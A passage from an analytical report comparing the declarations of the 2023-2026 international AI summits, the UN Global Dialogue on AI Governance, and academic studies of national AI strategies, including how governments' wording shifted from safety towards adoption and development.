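Governments produced the plans described so far separately. Since 2023 they have also met at AI summits, where they announce plans, compare them and respond to one another. Each of the first four summits ended with a joint declaration. Every government there decides whether to sign the same text, so outsiders can compare those decisions more easily than long national strategies.

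### Four declarations

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed the first summit declaration at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or because they do not do what people intend. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

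Governments also used the early summits to announce new institutions. The United States announced its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley Park, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023). President Yoon of South Korea announced a Korean institute at the Seoul summit in May 2024, as Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* reported.

At the Seoul summit, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), whose title already placed safety alongside innovation and inclusion. They also agreed to launch an international network of safety institutes, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a separate statement at the AI Seoul Summit (2024). Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley Park but are not listed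 among the signatories to the ministers' statement.

| Official name and date | Who signed | Wording on safety | Promises that outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Possible "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models | Another summit in 2024; support for a research network on frontier safety |
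| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | AI should be "safe, innovative and inclusive" | A network of safety institutes; safety frameworks from companies before the next summit |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries at first and 61 later, with the EU and the African Union Commission, but not the United States or Britain | "Safe" and "secure" in a list of desirable qualities | A platform for public-interest AI; a coalition on AI and the environment |
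| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, with a few later additions | "Secure, trustworthy and robust" AI; no use of "safe" or "safety" | A shared collection of testing tools; data from companies on how people use AI |

Signatory totals for the last two summits vary because governments kept adding their names. The Indian news site ThePrint counted 58 countries in Paris, while the environmental conference organiser Climate Action later counted 61. For New Delhi, published figures range from 86 countries to the 91 countries and organisations in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

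Companies made the most precise promise of the summit series. In Seoul, 16 developers from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish, by the Paris summit, how it would measure severe risks from its models and at what point it would consider a risk intolerable. Because the promise required a public document by a set date, anyone could check who kept it. By early 2025, about a dozen companies had published frameworks, and several signatories had missed the deadline.

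### Paris: the consultation and the text

France organised the third summit and chaired it with India. In autumn 2024, the French organisers and their partners consulted more than 10,000 citizens and about 200 expert organisations on what the summit should achieve. Most participants wanted the benefits of AI, but also firm guardrails and independent oversight. The organisers had by then chosen five themes for the summit: trust in AI, which covered safety; public-interest AI; the future of work; innovation and culture; and global governance.

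The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) calls for AI to be ethical, safe and secure, among other things. It praises the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and notes the companies' voluntary commitments, but does not repeat the warning about catastrophic harm. The statement includes some of the safety vocabulary used by the people consulted, but it adds no new test, threshold or oversight body and does not provide the oversight they had asked for.

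The Paris summit's concrete results were in other fields. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* reports that founding members launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) lists 91 partners in a coalition on AI's environmental effects, including 37 technology companies but only ten countries.

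Diplomats had settled the wording at least three days before the summit opened. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a version for EU delegations dated 7 February, differs from the previous version only by "a minor update in the title". The US and UK governments almost certainly knew the text too, so a last-minute surprise does not explain their refusal to sign it.

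### Vance's speech

Vice President JD Vance spoke in Paris on 11 February 2025, three weeks after President Trump took office and five months before the White House published its action plan. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) recalls his dismissal of "hand-wringing about safety".

Vance said the administration aimed to keep American AI in the lead, oppose regulation that could stifle the industry, keep AI free of ideological bias, and make sure American workers gained from it. He criticised the EU's rules on online platforms and data protection, and warned other governments against tightening their rules on American technology companies. He also advised them not to buy from authoritarian states, by which he clearly meant China. He conceded that some safety concerns remained.

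The speech was a good guide to what followed, even though it made no binding commitments. All four aims reappeared in the July plan. But nothing in the speech pointed to the frontier testing in that plan or to the export control on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

On the day Vance spoke, the European Commission adopted a work programme that withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the law. Some observers attributed the withdrawal to the speech, but the speech cannot have caused it, because the Commission had to prepare its programme beforehand. American pressure in the preceding weeks may have contributed, but the shared date is not evidence that it did.

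### Two refusals with different reasons

The United States published no detailed objections to the Paris statement, and Vance's speech is the closest it came to an explanation. A British government spokesperson said ministers agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Britain joined other initiatives at the summit, and within days renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

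One government refused because it disliked the whole approach, while Britain said the text did too little. A foreign ministry that read both refusals as votes against AI safety would have been wrong about Britain, whose institute received substantial new funding later that year.

A refusal is still more informative than a signature. The statement imposed no duties, so a government could sign it whatever its intentions. Refusing meant disappointing the French hosts and attracting questions from the press, so a government would not refuse without some reason. But a refusal shows only that a government objects to something, and readers need its explanation, and then its later conduct, to identify the objection.

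A country that didn't sign the Paris summit's statement did not necessarily refuse to. People from over 100 countries took part in the summit, and at most 61 countries signed. Few analysts asked about the countries that didn't sign, other than the United States and Britain. Those two stood out because Britain had started the summit series and both had signed at Bletchley Park and Seoul.

### India's guidelines and the New Delhi agenda

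India had settled its domestic approach to AI three months before it hosted the fourth summit. In January 2025 its information technology ministry published an expert subcommittee's draft governance guidelines and received more than 2,500 submissions. The final India AI Governance Guidelines came out that November. They state that a separate AI law was not needed at that stage and favour existing law, voluntary measures and technical tools. One of their seven principles is "Innovation over restraint", and the last covers safety, resilience and sustainability. The guidelines also provide for a national database of AI incidents and give research and testing tasks to India's AI Safety Institute.

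The draft already included the incident database, a coordinating committee of ministries and the preference for existing law, so the replies seem to have refined the policy more than they changed its direction.

Much of this approach carried over to the summit. India arranged the agenda under seven "chakras", or pillars, most of them about access, skills, science and growth. The passage on trust in the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) recommends "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies "that enable innovation". These recommendations are close in substance to the Indian guidelines.

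India called the working group that prepared this pillar "Safe and Trusted AI", but the heading in the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI". India had no evident domestic reason to avoid the word "safety", which it kept in its own guidelines and in the name of its institute. The United States had dropped the word from the name of its testing centre eight months earlier, and India wanted an American signature. The most likely explanation is that negotiators changed the heading to get that signature, though no public record shows who asked for the change.

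The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, already has "secure" in the heading and matches the final text almost word for word. Three days later, the Council circulated the version that the European Commission was to endorse for the EU. So the wording was fixed before the summit, but India still delayed publication afterwards. The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to ‘maximise’ signatories* attributes the delay to an effort to get as many signatories as possible.

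The delay secured endorsements from rival countries, including Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and China and the United States. Like non-binding messages between rivals, a joint text has to be vague, and this one had to be vague enough for the most reluctant signatory to accept. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public.

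### Why the United States signed

Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that AI governance had to be local and that a focus on speculative risks protected established companies and shut out developing countries. Common Dreams, an American progressive news site, concluded that the United States would apparently not sign the declaration, but the United States signed it within days.

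The prediction failed because the declaration did not contain what Kratsios had rejected. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times in a few pages. Governments promise to respect national sovereignty and mostly "take note" of new platforms and principles, a diplomatic phrase that does not even commit them to approval. Brookings inferred that the administration may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. That fits the American statement on AI that 35 countries signed in Washington four months later.

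The administration also had a commercial reason not to refuse a second time, since it wanted to sell American AI in India and elsewhere, and another refusal would have embarrassed the host. According to The Daily Tribune, the United States and India released their own declaration in favour of an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". Nolan (2026) reported in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that India also joined Pax Silica, the American supply chain initiative.

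Kratsios used his speech to present the American action plan to potential customers and to add to it. He announced a "National Champions Initiative" to include partner countries' own AI companies in American export packages, finance from several American agencies, and a programme to send technical volunteers to help countries use AI. These announcements were much more informative than the signature for a foreign official deciding whether to buy American AI. He also repeated his office's argument from the previous autumn that people's trust in AI depends on policies that safeguard the public interest.

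The declaration's safety measures are voluntary, but it has only one short section on security and trust. The only new measure in that section is the "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for testing AI. This is limited support for the view of MeriTalk, an American trade publication on government technology, that the signature marked a global shift towards voluntary safety measures.

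Britain also signed the New Delhi text, which casts some doubt on its reasons for refusing to sign in Paris. It had found the Paris statement unclear about global governance and weak on national security, but the New Delhi text has almost nothing on either. British ministers may have changed their minds, or valued good relations with India. The simplest explanation is that in 2025 they had also been reluctant to sign something that Washington would not, although Downing Street denied this.

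### From safety to industry?

Many accounts of the summits describe a move from safety to industry. The titles fit this description, changing from "Safety" to "Action" and then "Impact". TIME wrote in February 2026 that governments had first met to coordinate against threats from advanced AI. Kratsios approved of the new titles but doubted that they were "much more than cosmetic", because he thought international forums still spread fear.

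The wording of the declarations changed along with the titles. "Safe" or "safety" appears more than a dozen times in the Bletchley Park declaration and never in the New Delhi one. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley Park, all except Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi text, so governments that had warned of catastrophe in 2023 were willing to leave the warning out. The larger number of signatories may have contributed to the change, since most of the newcomers have no frontier developers and have more urgent needs.

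Industry was only part of what replaced safety as the summits' focus. The main additions were the environment and public-interest AI in Paris, and training, energy efficiency and access for poorer countries in New Delhi. Brookings describes the new focus as "diffusion, adoption, and development outcomes", which is more accurate than "industry". It adds that the New Delhi summit, which India opened to 300,000 people, was more a trade show than a policy conference. India expected over $200 billion of investment in the following two years.

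The claim is weakest for the work that went on outside the declarations.

- **The International AI Safety Report.** The Bletchley Park summit led to this review of the scientific evidence, which the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. A new edition came out shortly before the New Delhi summit, where Bengio presented it. According to Brookings, it deals with tests for dangerous capabilities and with "if-then" commitments, under which a developer takes set precautions once a model reaches a given level. It also admits how immature many of the tests are.
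- **The network of institutes.** Its members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. They have since taken "safety" out of the network's name in favour of measurement, evaluation and science, but they still work together.
- **Testing before release.** The American centre made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.
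- **The Hiroshima process.** The G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. The OECD introduced a reporting system for it at the Paris summit, and a revised version followed in May 2026.

The kind of promise companies made at the summits did change. In Seoul they promised to define risks they would not accept. In New Delhi they made two voluntary promises, to share anonymised findings about how people use AI and to improve tests in more languages and cultural settings. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes the first, which should help governments plan for changes in employment. Neither New Delhi promise would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

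Safety work continued mainly among scientists, testing institutes and companies, while heads of government stopped making joint promises about it. A foreign reader who followed only the summit declarations would have missed most of this work. But scientists and testing institutes cannot require companies to act on their findings. Governments could, but they no longer discuss such duties in their joint declarations.

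### The United Nations dialogue

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly had established it by resolution, and all 193 member states could take part. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations, which included more than 60 ministers.

The organisers consulted for six months beforehand and received over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries develop, use and govern AI. Most of the other groups put safety first. This is some of the best evidence available on why the summits changed course, because it shows that many governments had different priorities from researchers and campaigners.

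The reply from the OECD (2026) reproduces the question, which asked respondents to choose at most four priorities from a list that the General Assembly had drawn up. A government could choose both capacity-building and "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", so the results show which priorities came first but do not show that governments reject safety.

The dialogue ended without a declaration for governments to sign. Instead, the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of agreement, and the first two concern AI's promise for development and the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills. Agreement is easier to announce when governments don't have to sign or refuse, but outsiders then have less evidence of each country's position and have to look at speeches and at whom each country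 sent.

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. In February, five months before the dialogue first met, Kratsios had complained that it maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". By sending an official below ministerial rank, the United States could show its disapproval and still hear what others said. The European Commission sent a director-general, who asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

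A separate UN panel of 40 scientists and other experts presented its first report at the meeting. Bengio is one of the panel's two chairs, so he now leads both major international reviews of AI risk. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. The chairs made no policy recommendations for fear of politicising the evidence.

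China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave most attention to inclusion and the digital divide in *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The article also reported that the UN secretary-general wanted any agreement to put safety first, especially for children, but it left out the panel's finding on control and the submissions in which most non-governmental groups had ranked safety first.

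The dialogue's second session will take place in New York in May 2027. The dialogue has no mandate to meet after that, whereas the scientific panel has a three-year mandate.

### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), and the United Arab Emirates will host the one after it. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The summit's two priorities are prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The word "safe" has returned to the agenda, though "safe use" refers more to the people and organisations that apply AI than to the companies that build frontier models. The government put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory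 CERN, in charge of preparations.

Switzerland could also draw on a small consultation that two private organisations ran with Swiss officials taking part. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) combines a roundtable in April with 55 written submissions. Contributors were frustrated with summits that "produce principles without implementation". They wanted things governments could use afterwards, such as audit templates, pilot projects and compatible safety evaluation methods. The organisers did not attribute any comments, so foreign readers cannot tell which requests came from companies and which from civil society.

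Two subjects stood out in the replies: open and sovereign digital infrastructure, and AI's effect on security, humanitarian law and human rights, including its use by armed forces. Covering military AI would be a departure for the series, since the Paris signatories had limited their statement to civil uses of AI "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The Federal Council did not mention military AI when it announced its priorities in August. Contributors had also asked the organisers to explain how such submissions would affect the outcome, but the announcement did not.

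## What studies comparing many national strategies have found

Most of the cases so far involve large or rich countries whose plans drew attention abroad. Researchers have also compared dozens of strategies at a time, by hand or with software. Their counts show how common a feature is, which helps foreign readers judge what is unusual in a plan. For example, foreign readers learn little about a government's intentions from a chapter on ethics if nearly every government writes one.

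### What nearly every strategy contains

In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched for national AI strategies in 205 countries and territories and found that 95 had published one by the end of 2025. They read 74 strategies, counting updated versions separately, and recorded the goals, methods and principles in each, along with the passage that supported each entry.

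| Element | Strategies, out of 74 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 | 92% |
| Building national capacity | 61 | 82% |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 | 80% |
| Respect for human dignity | Fewer than 35 | Under half |
| A focus on laws and regulation | Fewer than 30 | Under 40% |
| Encouraging public consultation | Fewer than 30 | Under 40% |
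| Human rights as a goal | 23 | 31% |
| National security as a goal | 15 | 20% |

A foreign ministry can learn almost nothing from a new plan's mention of ethical AI, because 68 of the 74 strategies mention it. A focus on regulation is more distinctive. These frequencies are real, unlike the invented 90% and 70% in the earlier example about safety chapters, but the ministry also needs to know whether cautious governments make a given promise more often than others do. Faveri and Bhasin did not check what governments did after publishing their strategies.

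Studies comparing national AI strategies suggest that national security may rarely appear in them because governments cover it in separate defence strategies. The American plan of 2025, which the president's national security adviser signed, was still unusual in putting so much of its safety policy under national security.

*Charting the AI Landscape* (Radu, 2026) compared 25 countries' strategies on eight subjects, including public funding, regulation and the environment. It found that only a minority stated an ambition to lead in technical standards or domestic hardware, and that most deferred to existing international standards. A government can say it wants to be an AI leader without naming any area in which it expects to lead.

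### Which governments write about ethics

Fatima and colleagues, whose typology of signals appeared earlier, also asked what kinds of country devote the most space to ethics and governance in their plans. They started from an earlier analysis of the 34 national plans that existed in January 2020. It used 37 codes, grouped under six themes, and scored each plan 1 for every code present and 0 for every code absent. Fatima and colleagues used five of the themes: public services, research, data, algorithmic ethics, and governance.

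They then gathered 53 measures of the countries' politics and economies and reduced them to 17, in five groups: democracy, effective government, openness to social reform, political participation and the technical environment.

Their method, fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, looks for combinations of conditions that go with a result instead of estimating the separate effect of each condition. Researchers first rate each country's membership in a set from 0 to 1. On a ten-point democracy index, for example, Fatima and colleagues treated a score of 8 or more as full membership and 5 as the midpoint. A country's membership in a combination of sets is the lowest of its memberships in those sets. If its membership is 0.9 in "democratic" and 0.7 in "weak in technology", its membership in "democratic and weak in technology" is 0.7. Software then lists the combinations in a "truth table"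 and removes conditions that make no difference to the result.

Consistency measures how reliably countries with a combination show the result, and coverage measures how much of the result the combination accounts for. Suppose three countries have memberships of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 in a combination, and of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 in the set of plans that say a lot about ethics. Each country's overlap is the smaller of its two memberships, so the overlaps are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, which total 1.5. Consistency is the total overlap divided by the combination's total of 1.6, which is 0.94. Coverage is the total overlap divided by the ethics total of 2.1, which is 0.71.

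In the real data, every combination that led to a high score on ethics included democracy and a weak technical environment. New Zealand, India, Lithuania, Spain and Uruguay were among the countries that fitted these combinations. Twelve democracies with stronger technical environments, including Britain, Canada and Denmark, met all the other conditions but did not score high. The combinations had a consistency of 0.81 but a coverage of only 0.43, so they left more than half of the attention to ethics unexplained.

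The result for governance was similar but less clear-cut. Six combinations of conditions led to a high score, and the one with the greatest coverage was democracy together with openness to reform. Democracies with weak technical environments again ranked near the top of the truth table.

Fatima and colleagues suggest that countries without much of an AI industry want protection from tools brought in from abroad, and can build ethical rules into their own systems from the start. Alternatively, governments with AI companies to protect may be wary of promising rules that could burden them. The study cannot separate these explanations. Its measure of the technical environment combines conditions for firms with public support for research, so it does not measure how good a country is at AI.

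The findings on authoritarian governments are weaker because they come from very few cases. Only Russia and the United Arab Emirates appeared in the combinations for low attention to ethics, and only the Emirates appeared in the one for governance. The average can also be misleading when applied to one country. China, for example, kept its 2017 promise of AI regulations ahead of schedule.

Ethical language has also become almost universal since 2020. Faveri and Bhasin's sample includes 48 strategies from 2020 or later, and they found references to ethics throughout the period. Checking only whether a strategy mentions ethics will therefore distinguish between today's governments less well than it did between the first 34.

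### A map of 56 strategies

Commentators often sort countries into an American model led by innovation, a European one led by regulation and a Chinese one led by the state. *How countries write their AI futures* (Antoine and Chalmers) argues that these labels describe different things. "Innovation" describes what a country wants from AI, "regulation" describes how it plans to govern AI, and "state-led" describes a bit of both.

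One study scored the latest AI strategy of each of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The strategies came from x.Machina, a database the researchers co-founded. The scores are based on the whole text rather than a list of keywords, so two strategies can get similar scores even if they use different vocabulary.

They then placed the countries on a map with two axes. The horizontal axis, governance orientation, compares how much a text discusses ethics and regulation with how much it discusses growth and innovation. The vertical axis, functional emphasis, measures how much a text discusses what the government wants to deliver, such as growth, innovation, public services and data infrastructure. Growth and innovation count towards both axes, so the two are not fully independent. The four groups are based on all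 eight themes, including workforce and climate, which are on neither axis.

| Group, as Antoine and Chalmers name it | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Balanced (Ethics + Regulation), the largest | France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Mexico |
| Growth-oriented (Climate + Data) | United States, Britain, Australia, Denmark, Sweden, Italy, Brazil, Bangladesh |
| Balanced (Economic + Public) | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia, Argentina |
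| Low-salience (Ethics + Regulation) | Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

The map is good evidence that national strategies do not fall into three blocs. EU members are spread across all four groups, and India and Japan are grouped with China, though few would describe them as following a Chinese model.

Antoine and Chalmers go further and argue that the three-model account misleads anyone trying to anticipate "regulatory direction", and that reading the texts along their two dimensions is more reliable. They do not test this against the laws that countries later passed, and existing laws count against it. Denmark and Sweden share a group with the United States, but the EU's AI Act binds companies in those two countries and not in America. The Act may even be one reason some European strategies say little about regulation, since the EU already regulates AI.

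France and Saudi Arabia show that two national strategies can give similar weight to ethics and regulation when only one of the countries has a law with penalties. France is subject to the AI Act. Digital Action, a group that campaigns on technology and human rights, covers AI strategies and ethical frameworks in Saudi Arabia and seven other countries in the Middle East and North Africa in its *New Report* (2026). The report describes the region's safeguards as "weak, voluntary, or simply absent", however advanced a country was in adopting AI.

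### One country in two places

Antoine and Chalmers used the July 2025 action plan to place the United States on the map. They acknowledge that its position would be different if they used the shorter, narrower legislative recommendations that the same administration issued eight months later, in March 2026.

Antoine and Chalmers say this is "part of the point", because governments write each policy text for a purpose and keep replacing them. That is a fair defence of the map as a description of documents, but it helps a foreign ministry less, because the ministry wants to know about the government and could mistake a change in the type of document for a change of policy. A ministry could make the same mistake when comparing China's Shanghai plan with its "AI Plus" instructions.

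A score for how much a text says about a subject also doesn't show what the government wants to do about it. The group that includes the United States has climate in its name, but the name describes the group as a whole and may not fit every member. In the American plan, the White House ordered officials to delete references to climate change from a guide to AI risk, so a reader who took the group's name as a description of American policy would get the direction wrong.

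The choice of software matters too. Leam (2026) reports in *AI archetypes for policy analysis* that Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle tried four ways of using AI to analyse 63 United Nations texts and found no technical criterion for choosing among them. People still had to interpret the results. Two teams could therefore score the same strategies differently without either making a mistake.

Translation is a further problem. Faveri and Bhasin excluded 11 strategies because they were not in English, and acknowledge that they may have missed goals and principles found only in those documents. Strategies that have been translated reflect some of the translator's choices. For example, the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so a program that scores the two as separate themes will record the translator's choice as the government's priority.

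### Do governments copy one another?

Faveri and Bhasin found that strategies had grown more alike, especially after 2020, and concluded that newcomers were under growing pressure to follow the early movers. Their evidence for the trend is fairly thin. They counted how often each element appeared in each year, but 18 of the 74 strategies came out in 2019 and only three in 2017. They considered using percentages but rejected them because, with so few strategies a year, one document could change the result a lot. They also say that their study shows what converged and when, but doesn't establish why.

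Similarities between national strategies do not prove that countries influenced one another. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of the lists that governments publish of their own AI systems, notes that similar documents may come from similar administrative problems, widely shared norms or a limited vocabulary for describing AI. These explanations also apply to national strategies.

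The strongest evidence for diffusion in Faveri and Bhasin's data comes from Africa. National strategies there closely matched the African Union's continental strategy on growth, ethical use and data protection, and only two national goals were missing from the continental strategy. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with few AI policy specialists used it as a template. The African Union adopted its strategy in 2024, so Kenya could have drawn on it in 2025, but Mauritius could not have, because it published its own strategy in 2018.

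The publication dates weaken Faveri and Bhasin's European comparison. They write that Ireland's 2024 strategy "mirrors" the European Commission's ambition for global leadership, and that Italy's strategy from the same year echoes the Commission's approach to skills. The EU strategy in their references is the AI Continent Action Plan, which Ireland and Italy cannot have copied because it came out in April 2025. An earlier EU plan from 2018 may have influenced all three documents.

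Another team, at George Mason University, used topic models, which are programs that group words that tend to occur together into topics and estimate how much of each document belongs to each topic. In *AI's shadow global governance*, Singh, a member of the team, describes Spain as close to both the Latin American and the EU countries, and Sweden as close to the EU on one topic and to Finland on another. He concludes that "the weak are learning from each other". Researchers at the university also found that the leading AI countries, such as the United States, China and Japan, had more distinctive topics.

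This pattern could arise because governments with fewer resources borrow from their neighbours and partners, or because they have similar problems. Poorer countries all have to find computing power and train engineers, so they would write about both even without reading each other's plans.

Borrowed wording would be stronger evidence, and researchers can search for it. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026), a study of American states' advice to schools, counted the exact runs of five, eight and ten words that any two documents shared. Short runs can match by chance, but a run of ten words is unlikely to. The study also used a language model to find closely paraphrased sentences, a method that would help with translated strategies.

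Their example of copying involves Utah, West Virginia and a template from an organisation called TeachAI. Comparing only the two states might have suggested that one had copied the other, when both could have used the template. National governments also have templates, in the texts of the OECD, the African Union and the EU. Counting shared phrases cannot show who copied whom, so researchers would still need to check dates and drafts.

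### Goals without the means to reach them

Other studies have checked whether governments provide the means to carry out what they promise. Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, used OECD data to match strategies' goals with their instruments, such as grants or regulations, and with the methods governments used to look ahead. In the more coherent strategies, goals for economic competitiveness came with substantial funding for innovation. Goals for ethical AI often lacked matching regulation. The paper gives its sample only as "15-20" strategies, so the result is better treated as a pattern to check than a measured frequency.

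Faveri and Bhasin found ethics in 68 strategies and a focus on law or regulation in fewer than 30, and Digital Action found ethical language without enforceable rights. Britain and Canada likewise funded computing but put off duties for AI developers. Timing may explain part of the difference, because ministers can usually announce a grant sooner than they can pass a law.

A government's resources may also differ from those its strategy describes. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divided the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from raw materials to finished models, and compared the actual positions of 47 countries and territories with 117 policy documents. They found that in some countries, what the government held and what its policy named were "two different lists". The documents concentrated on familiar end products such as language models and often missed materials,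 packaging and networking hardware.

Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of the recorded activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, but four activities take place in Vietnam, including the assembly and testing of chips. A foreign government that assesses Vietnam only by its strategy could overlook factories there that matter to its own chip supply.

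Digital Action could not find Tunisia's national AI strategy, although the government and the press had both referred to it. Studies of published strategies leave out such countries, so they probably make governments look more open than they are.

### A reading for the Dutch foreign ministry

The Dutch foreign ministry commissioned a more practical comparison while preparing a strategy for AI diplomacy. It asked Clingendael, the Dutch institute of international relations, what it could learn from Britain, Denmark, France and Singapore. For the resulting report, *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy*, Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes (2026) read the countries' strategies, looked at their budgets, institutions, stalled bills and diplomatic conduct, and met experts and representatives of the countries.

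They then scored each country on four subjects: research on AI safety and auditing; responsibility, privacy and sovereignty; attracting investment; and seeking international consensus. Two of these have little to do with how much space a strategy gives a theme. For example, a government's willingness to seek consensus shows in the agreements it signs and whom it works with.

The approach used by Heijmans and colleagues separates countries that the text map puts together. Britain and Denmark, for example, are both in Antoine and Chalmers' growth-oriented group. Heijmans and colleagues found that Britain worked closely with large American technology companies and had almost no AI-specific regulation, while Denmark was sceptical of the same companies, operated under EU law and paid for open Danish-language models so that its public services would depend less on American models.

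Budgets also indicate national priorities. France earmarked almost €2.5 billion for its AI strategy. Denmark set aside about €8.4 million for three of its four main initiatives and a further €4.1 million for the fourth, a taskforce on AI in public services that is meant to save at least 50 million working hours a year by 2035. Public budgets don't include all Danish investment in AI, because a charitable foundation paid for most of the country's AI supercomputer.

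Heijmans and colleagues also examined the institutions themselves, not just their names. France announced an institute for AI testing and security in February 2025, as Britain and Singapore had done earlier. But the French government expressly did not create a new legal body, and the institute mainly coordinates existing agencies. A program that searched the strategies for safety institutes would probably count all three as the same commitment.

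Heijmans and colleagues chose four countries for their strengths, so readers can conclude little from their findings about the other 90 or so countries with strategies. The scores depend on the researchers' judgement, and they give no rule that others could use to reproduce the scores.

They also seem to have misread Britain. They write that it refused to sign the Paris summit's statement because of the risk of overregulation, but the government's stated objections concerned global governance and national security. They also treat a stalled bill to create an "AI Authority" as part of a government strategy to please American investors, but the bill came from an opposition member of the House of Lords, and such bills rarely pass under any government. The government's failure to consult on its own promised law would have been better evidence.

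They cautioned that most of the policies were too new to evaluate, and advised the Netherlands to start from its own interests instead of copying another country. They saw Singapore as the most useful model for a small country because it concentrates on a few sectors, such as finance and logistics, and builds tools that companies can use to test their AI systems.

The Dutch ministry commissioned a study of other countries' strategies before finishing its own. This is clearer evidence that governments learn from each other than any of the similarities software has found between strategies. Because the study is public, researchers will be able to trace the idea through it if the Dutch strategy adopts Singapore's approach to testing, instead of inferring the connection from a resemblance.
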